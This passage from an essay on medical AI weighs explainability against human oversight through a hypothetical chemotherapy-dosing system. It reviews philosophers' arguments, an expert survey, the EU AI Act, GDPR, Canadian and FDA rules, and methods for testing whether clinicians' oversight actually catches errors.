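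A study of reasoning puzzles supports Buijsman better. Participants who got only answers from a chatbot relied on it more than those who also got explanations, and kept relying on it after it became less accurate. A dosing system might also become less accurate if the hospital started treating older patients or its laboratory changed how it measured kidney function. The accuracy figures from before the purchase would then be misleading, and an explanation might help an oncologist notice the decline.

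Buijsman accepts that most experiments with current explanation methods show little or no improvement in people's decisions. He thinks this is because the methods don't give people a real understanding of the system. He may be right, but a hospital can use only the methods available now.

### Correcting mistakes later

Accuracy at the time of purchase doesn't measure how quickly people can correct a system afterwards. Buijsman points out that someone may accept the facts behind a decision but still dispute the reasoning, which is hard to do without knowing what the reasoning was. Engineers may also repair faults faster if they know the causes.

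Suppose an opaque dosing system and an interpretable one each serve 10,000 patients a year. In the first year, the opaque system recommends ten dangerous doses and the interpretable one recommends 15. If engineers can remove 10% of the opaque system's remaining errors each year and 40% of the interpretable system's, the opaque system will have recommended about 27 dangerous doses after three years and the interpretable one about 29. After four years, the totals are about 34 and 33, so the interpretable system is safer overall, although its first-year patients face five more dangerous recommendations than the opaque system's.

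These repair rates are invented, and Buijsman admits that hoping for more targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Engineers who know why a neural network failed often can't do better than retrain it on different data. Engineers can also find some faults without an explanation. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the moon's shape and colour made the cause fairly obvious.

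Buijsman accepts that outcomes give no reason to reject an opaque system if it still gives better results once human use and later correction are counted. London and Buijsman could then settle much of their disagreement by measuring what happens to patients. But Buijsman also wants explanations for reasons that don't depend on outcomes. He cites legal philosophers who hold that a court should let defendants present evidence even when it could reach the right verdict without hearing them. A patient may likewise want the reasons for her dose so that she can take part in the decision. Accuracy figures would help her object to the hospital's use of the system, but not to her own dose.

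### A human instead of an explanation

Robbins offers some support for the supplier who relies on the oncologist's approval. He argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what makes it. When his daughter hits her brother, he expects her to say why, but he doesn't mind if she can't explain why she starts dancing. He thinks requiring all AI to be "explicable" is the same mistake as requiring it of all children. For instance, a bank's software can block a suspicious payment without giving reasons, because the customer can confirm that she made it.

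If the dose needs explaining, rather than the system, an oncologist with her own reasons for the dose could explain it even if the system stayed opaque. But she would not explain it just by signing off on it, and Robbins concludes that people should not leave a decision that needs an explanation to an opaque system.

It is harder to tell which decisions need explanations. Robbins says that decisions that could cause harm need them, but he exempts software that detects cancerous moles because a "malignant" result leads only to a biopsy and doctors themselves struggle to describe what a malignant mole looks like. He does not discuss the opposite error, in which the software calls a melanoma harmless and a potentially fatal cancer goes untreated.

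He also exempts software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. If it misses a case, he says, the outcome is no worse than without the software. But he acknowledges in a footnote that operators might assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software detects one. Errors by either system could be fatal, yet measuring how often each misses a case would probably protect people better than explaining its results. This counts against the idea that the need for an explanation always rises with the severity of the possible harm.

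### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins also argues that explanations cannot make machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, suitable for decisions that need explaining:

1. If a decision needs an explanation, a person must be able to check that the system's reasons are acceptable.
2. To check them, that person must already know which reasons are acceptable.
3. If people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program.
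4. So machine learning is either unacceptable, because nobody can check its reasons, or unnecessary.

His example is a bank that uses machine learning to assess loans. If the bank knows that an applicant's savings are a good reason for a decision and her height is a bad one, it could simply program the good reasons.

The third step is too strong, because someone can know which factors matter without knowing how much they matter. An oncologist knows that poor kidney function should lower the dose of certain drugs, but she may not know how much to lower it for a frail patient who also has low blood counts. A system could learn this from thousands of earlier patients. She could still roughly check its reasons, since a 20% reduction might look plausible to her, while a 20% increase would be clearly wrong.

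The second step is doubtful too, because people can recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. A doctor could see that asthma was no reason to send someone home, even if she couldn't list everything that affects the risk of death. The prediction may well have been accurate for patients who received the usual care, so testing its accuracy might not have revealed the danger of using it to decide who needed that care.

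Robbins allows that an explanation might reveal a reason nobody had considered. If a diagnostic system relied on a particular eye colour, researchers could test whether that colour was a sign of the disease and, if so, add it to an ordinary program. This would work well for one new sign, but less well if the system's accuracy came from combining thousands of weak signs.

Oncologists can already explain their standard dosing formula, so before buying an opaque system, the hospital should find out how much better the system is than the formula. If the difference is tiny, the hospital would be giving up explanations for little benefit.

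### What a panel of experts thought

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 30 AI experts whether "effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems". Of the 30, 23 (77%) disagreed or strongly disagreed, according to the Review's *AI Explainability*.

Many thought people need explanations to oversee a system properly. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that without insight into a system's conclusions, human involvement becomes a rubber stamp. Others said explanations have purposes besides helping a reviewer. Renato Leite Monteiro of the technology company e& argued that explanations let people understand and challenge decisions that affect them, and Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW mentioned that developers use them to find faults.

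Some of the experts questioned how much explanation is possible. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called AI explainability "a fallacy" because AI systems now rival the human brain in complexity. Teemu Roos of the University of Helsinki said modern systems have become too complex for people to insist on a clear description of their behaviour. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said strong oversight and expertise in the subject become critical when an explanation isn't possible. But she also said oversight doesn't remove the need for explainability, so in her view a human overseer may still need an explanation that isn't available.

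The vote records expert opinion and doesn't show which safeguard prevents more harm. The experts may also have understood the statement in different ways. If oversight counts as effective only when the reviewer understands the system's reasons, the statement is almost false by definition. If it counts as effective whenever the reviewer catches the errors, a pharmacist who catches wrong doses by working out each one from the patient's notes provides effective oversight without an explanation. Her check reduces the need for an explanation before the infusion, though investigators may still want one if she misses an error.

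The article also recommends comparing the rate at which reviewers reject a system's outputs in practice with the rate in testing. If the hospital's pharmacists rejected 4% of doses in testing but only 0.2% in practice, either the doses had improved or the pharmacists had stopped checking them carefully.

### An explanation instead of a human

According to Robbins, explanations are meant to let someone accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. They can't do this if nobody has the power to change the decision, which is a problem for the supplier who would remove the oncologist's approval.

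Suppose a patient learns from the dosing system's explanation that her dose was calculated for someone with healthy kidneys. She knows her kidneys are failing, so she recognizes a dangerous mistake. If nobody can correct the dose, she can only refuse the infusion and leave the tumour untreated.

Other mistakes would be harder for the patient to recognise. Robbins says that a rejected loan applicant may learn that her debts were too high for her income without knowing whether they were high enough to justify the rejection. Similarly, a patient who reads that her blood count lowered her dose by 15% may not know whether it justified that reduction. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows that the judgement is a good one. The patient may need an oncologist to tell her whether the explanation also justifies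 the dose.

An explanation can make a separate reviewer unnecessary if the recipient has enough knowledge and power to act on it. A woman with ringworm can read why an AI system recommended a cream for her rash, try the cream, and see a doctor if the rash spreads. In effect, she oversees the decision herself. This becomes less realistic as the potential harm becomes more severe. A patient having a stroke may be unconscious, and nobody can reverse a chemotherapy infusion after learning that it was wrong.

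Clinicians also need the power to intervene. Durán and Jongsma say that physicians are responsible for preventing harm as well as answering for mistakes, and an oncologist cannot prevent an overdose without being able to change the dose.

### Letting people make decisions they can explain

Buijsman proposes that people make the final decision for reasons they could give without mentioning the AI's output, with opaque systems only supporting them. The decision would then involve a human and come with an explanation, even if the AI itself were not explainable. He advises against opaque systems whose output is the same as the final decision or close to it. Blackman's review of the wider debate similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous opaque systems, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

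Buijsman gives the example of a system that suggests possible diagnoses for patients who may have sepsis, along with the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. Doctors then make the diagnosis from the test results, which they understand. This protects the diagnosis better than the steps before it. If the system never suggests the crucial test, the doctors may reach a wrong diagnosis that they can still explain. An investigator who asked why nobody had ordered the test might then have to explain the opaque system. Buijsman notes that his proposal assumes clinicians will keep the skill to decide which tests a patient needs.

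In a Swedish study of breast screening, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who normally examine each scan. As Buijsman describes it, the AI and the remaining radiologist worked independently, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. Screening became more efficient and more sensitive. The radiologist could explain her reading, and the doctor who did the further tests could explain the diagnosis. But if only the AI had flagged a possible cancer, the radiologist might not be able to tell the woman why she had to come back.

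Buijsman also describes a health insurer whose AI system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. Employees decide the rest without help from the AI, so an employee can explain every rejection, and people whose claims are paid have nothing to contest. The employees know the software did not approve the claims they see, which could make them suspicious. The insurer tries to avoid this by presenting the claims as complicated cases that need human attention, and employees approve a sizeable share of them.

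### What the hospital would gain and lose

The hospital's dosing system is the kind Buijsman advises against, because its output is the dose itself. The insurer's arrangement would not solve the problem. An insurer can automate payments because they don't harm the claimant, but too high a dose can poison the patient and too low a dose can let the tumour grow.

Breast screening offers a better model. An oncologist could calculate each dose with the standard formula while the system calculated its own in the background. If the two doses differed by more than, say, 15%, a pharmacist would recalculate the dose without seeing either number. The oncologist would then compare the two human calculations, look for the reason for any difference and decide on the dose. Because the system would only prompt a second check, she could explain the final dose from the patient's notes and the formula.

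Suppose oncologists using the formula make 50 dangerous errors in 10,000 doses, while the system would make ten. If the system raises an alarm for 40 of the oncologists' errors and the second calculation leads them to correct 30 of these, 20 dangerous doses reach patients. That is 30 fewer than without AI, but ten more than if the oncologists had given every patient the system's dose. The system would also raise false alarms. With 300 of them, the pharmacists would have to recalculate 340 doses, which would take 85 hours at 15 minutes each.

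The ten extra dangerous doses come with having an oncologist who can explain every dose. If the hospital had good evidence for these figures, Buijsman's argument from outcomes would support following the system, and the case for his proposal would depend on the patient's right to know the reasons for her dose and take part in the decision. Many patients might not think this worth the extra danger, since the citizens' juries strongly preferred accuracy in healthcare.

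If, over time, the alarms often turned out to be right about frail patients, researchers could test whether the formula gives such patients the wrong dose, and correct it if so. Oncologists would then make fewer errors and could still explain their doses. But the arrangement works only where someone can make the decision without the AI. At the rural eye clinic, the nurse cannot read a retina, so she has no diagnosis of her own to explain.

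## How laws tie explanation and oversight to risk

The law may determine when a hospital has to explain an AI decision or involve a person. Canada's federal government requires more of both as the possible impact of a decision grows. The EU's AI Act ties human oversight to risk but gives people a right to an explanation only for certain uses of AI. In the US, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations.

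### Which medical systems are high-risk in the EU

The AI Act reserves its main duties on transparency and oversight for "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify under Annex I, which lists product safety laws, including the EU's rules on medical devices, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. It can also qualify under Annex III, which lists uses. In healthcare, these include assessing eligibility for public healthcare, pricing health insurance and prioritising emergency patients, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

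The hospital's rash and dosing systems would probably both be high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which requires an independent assessment. Software belongs in class III, the highest, if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. Medical device law can therefore put the two systems in different classes based on severity, but the AI Act puts them in the same category. The Act defines risk as a combination of the severity and probability of harm, but nobody has to combine the two to decide whether a medical device is high-risk.

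### What the manufacturer must tell the hospital

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for the dosing system would have to state its expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. When appropriate, the instructions would also have to state how well it performs for particular groups, such as patients with failing kidneys.

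Most of this is transparency rather than explanation. The instructions must describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". The manufacturer of an opaque dosing system could argue that it complies if oncologists know how accurate the system is and when not to use it. A hospital could reply that nobody can use a dose appropriately without knowing whether the system considered the patient's kidneys. The wording allows both positions and does not expressly require fuller explanations when the possible harm is more severe.

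Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider owes information to the hospital, not directly to the patient. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures, including any tools that help staff interpret the output. Explanation in this part of the Act mainly serves to make human oversight possible.

### Oversight in proportion to risk

The law explicitly ties oversight to risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

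For the rash system, a dermatologist who checks a weekly sample and can switch the system off might be enough. An oncologist would have a strong reason to approve every chemotherapy dose. But Article 14 does not require a human in the loop for either system. It requires human checks of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from a distance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

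EU policymakers had considered a stricter position for medicine. In *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, Griesel and Matschak (2025) trace the article's history and cite a 2021 Commission document under which a human physician should make the final decision on whether and how to treat a patient. The European expert group was more flexible in 2019, allowing intensive testing to compensate for weaker oversight. Griesel and Matschak also note that every system the article covers is already high-risk, which limits how light the oversight can be.

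Article 14 depends heavily on oversight working. Oversight is meant partly to reduce risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so reviewers may have to catch errors that design and testing failed to prevent. The article's remedy for automation bias is to help reviewers "remain aware" of it. Awareness alone seems a weak protection, since errors in AI advice misled even doctors trained in AI.

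Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires hospitals themselves to choose reviewers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). An oncologist with forty doses to approve in a morning may have the competence and authority but not the support, if support includes enough time. The 2026 amendments weakened a separate duty to train staff about AI. Organisations originally had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development.

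### Which patients can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it doesn't cover most medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies to decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

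A patient whom an emergency triage system sends to the back of the queue could therefore qualify for an explanation. A cancer patient who receives a dangerous dose could qualify only if the dosing system also had a use listed in Annex III. The patient with a rash could not qualify. The legal text is narrower than Dennstädt and colleagues suggest when they describe hospitals' duty to explain as if it covered high-risk systems in general.

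The right also applies equally to all effects above a threshold of significance. The patient at the back of the queue has the same right whether the delay led to a painful night or her death. She can ask for the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The hospital might tell her that the software gave her a low priority because of her pulse and breathing, and that a nurse agreed. That answer might not explain why the software gave her pulse the weight it did. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must allow people to challenge a decision effectively, which would often require more detail.

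### When the EU duties begin

The EU has postponed much of this. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules on classifying, designing and using high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Articles 13 and 14 will therefore apply to emergency triage systems about eight months before they apply to the hospital's rash and dosing systems.

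The amending regulation describes a grace period for AI systems that predate the August 2028 deadline. If at least one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before then, the manufacturer can generally keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Two hospitals could therefore buy equally dangerous dosing systems in 2029 and receive different protections because one model was older.

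The duties may also narrow for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because product safety law already gives equal or better protection. The limits could affect Articles 13 and 14, but they must not reduce overall protection.

The EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, and the *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists its starting date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only if a system is high-risk, and the classification rules for Annex III do not apply until December 2027. A hospital might argue that no triage system is legally high-risk until then. A patient could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists.

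### When a clinician's involvement weakens the patient's claim

Patients may also have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. If an organisation makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Douglas, 2025, *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*).

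If the dosing system sets a woman's dose automatically, she has a good claim to information about how it did so. But if an oncologist considers the recommendation and approves it, the hospital can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that her claim therefore no longer applies. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox, because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

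The hospital cannot avoid Article 22 just by having someone sign off on the decision. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An oncologist who approves every dose without reading it would probably not meet that requirement.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated her score. SCHUFA disclosed only general information about its scoring and maintained that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, the woman might have had no way to learn the reasons, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to tell her.

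By analogy, a recommended dose could be an automated decision if the oncologist draws strongly on it. But the ruling was about a company that sent a score to a bank, and it doesn't settle how closely a clinician has to follow a recommendation before Article 22 applies. How often she overrules the system is poor evidence of how much she relies on it. If the system is wrong for one patient in 1,000, an oncologist who works out every dose herself and one who hardly looks at the recommendations may both change only one dose in 1,000. A court would need to know what each oncologist did before she accepted a recommendation.

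In February 2025, the Court also ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. For example, a cancer patient could be told that the recommended dose would have been twice as high if their kidneys had been healthy.

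The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful. Douglas doubts that complex models can provide such an explanation, since the usual explanation methods only approximate how these models reach their outputs. He concludes that the right is feasible only for interpretable models, and that organisations should not fully automate decisions with any other kind. This may go too far, since the hospital could learn exactly how the kidney result affected the dose by re-running an opaque system with a different result.

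The phone contract also shows that these rights do not closely follow how serious the harm is. A customer refused a €10 contract could demand an explanation, while a patient given a fatal dose may have no such right if her oncologist considered the recommendation carefully. The patient would still have other protections, such as national laws on informed consent, and the oncologist should be able to give her own reasons for the dose. The patient is worst off if the oncologist considered the recommendation enough to take the decision outside Article 22 but not enough to have reasons of her own.

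Article 86 of the AI Act closes this gap for the uses listed in Annex III, because a decision only has to be "on the basis of" an AI system's output. A clinician can take part without ending the right. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so the two laws fit together roughly like this:

| Who decides | Explanation of a chemotherapy dose | Explanation of an emergency triage decision |
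|---|---|---|
| The software alone | GDPR | GDPR, with Article 86 filling any gaps |
| A clinician who almost always follows the software | GDPR, if a court extends the SCHUFA ruling | Article 86, and possibly GDPR |
| A clinician who weighs the output against other evidence | Neither | Article 86 |

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties both explanation and human oversight to the seriousness of a decision. It applies to federal departments, which use a questionnaire to place each system at one of four levels. The table lists the main duties from the 2019 version. The government has since amended the directive, so the current wording may differ.

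| Level | Likely effects of a decision | Explanation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact, reversible and brief | A general explanation of common results, for example on a website | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate impact, probably reversible and short-term | On request, if the decision denies a benefit or service or involves other regulatory action | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
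| III | High impact, difficult to reverse and ongoing | Automatically with any such decision | People must intervene at specific points and make the final decision |
| IV | Very high impact, irreversible and perpetual | Automatically with any such decision | People must intervene at specific points and make the final decision |

The duty to explain increases twice, first from general information to an individual explanation on request, and then to an individual explanation that people receive without asking. The duty to involve a human increases once, between levels II and III. Neither increases at level IV, although the 2019 version added other safeguards there, including approval by the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

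Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them, so a department cannot avoid explaining a decision by having an official approve it. The levels also take account of how reversible a decision's effects are. Their descriptions do not mention error rates, so they are closer to a scale of severity than of risk.

The levels apply to federal departments rather than Canadian hospitals, but they show how the approach might work for the two systems. A wrong cream would usually have a level I or II impact, so the rash system could decide alone, even for the rare patient with a dangerous rash. The dosing system would probably belong at level IV, so an oncologist would have to make the final decision.

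The explanation duty would fit the dosing system less well. At the higher levels, it covers refusals and regulatory action, which suits a department that turns down benefit applications. But an overdose comes from treatment the patient received, so a hospital that copied the directive would have to extend the duty to decisions to give treatment that could harm patients.

Requiring a human to make the final decision also assumes that the human will improve it. An official could meet this requirement whether they correct most of a system's errors or none.

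### When American software is not a medical device

American law treats a clinician's ability to review a recommendation as a reason for lighter regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
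3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. To meet the fourth condition, a manufacturer should describe details such as the software's inputs, the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and the results of testing. Some of this is transparency about the system in general, but a clinician also needs information about the individual patient, such as whether an important test result was missing.

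The rash system analyses photographs, so it fails the first condition and is a device however well it explains its diagnoses. The dosing system uses a patient's weight, kidney function and blood counts, so it could meet the first two conditions. If it also let an oncologist review the basis of each dose, it might avoid regulation as a device, even though its mistakes are usually far more dangerous than the rash system's.

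The answer for the dosing system also depends on whether it recommends a single dose. Under its earlier guidance, the FDA treated software as a device if it recommended one specific treatment rather than a set of options. Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. To qualify, the manufacturer might have to show that no other dose would be clinically appropriate for the patient.

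The FDA regards software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a medical device because a clinician may not have time to review its reasons. The law addresses this danger by bringing the software under the FDA's authority, rather than by requiring a longer explanation that nobody could read in time. The manufacturer may then have to provide evidence of safety before selling the software, though the public evidence for many devices is limited.

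For less urgent decisions, the American approach gives manufacturers a good reason to explain their recommendations. But it lets a clinician's opportunity to review a recommendation replace FDA scrutiny. Software can meet the fourth condition by enabling that review, even if the clinician never does it. If oncologists overlooked signs that an unregulated dosing system was faulty, as most clinicians in the *JAMA* trial did with a biased AI, patients would have neither an effective reviewer nor a regulator's assessment of the software.

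### Testing whether oversight works

The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might directly check the quality of oversight under Article 14. The methods range from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective.

Whether a regulator uses a checklist or a test could matter a great deal for the dosing system. Suppose two hospitals have trained their oncologists, warned them about automation bias and given them a button that stops the system. Both hospitals would pass a checklist. If the regulator tested the oncologists with deliberately wrong doses, it might find that they corrected 70% of the doses at one hospital and 10% at the other.

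Such a test would need enough wrong doses to be reliable. If oncologists corrected seven out of ten, the margin of error would be roughly 28 percentage points, so the regulator could not be confident that they would correct at least half of errors in the long run. If they corrected 35 out of 50, the margin would be about 13 points, and the regulator could be fairly confident of this. If only one dose in 50 were wrong, to keep the test realistic, the oncologists would have to review 2,500 doses to encounter 50 wrong ones, which would take about 83 hours at two minutes per dose. A regulator might reasonably require this for chemotherapy but accept a checklist for the rash system.
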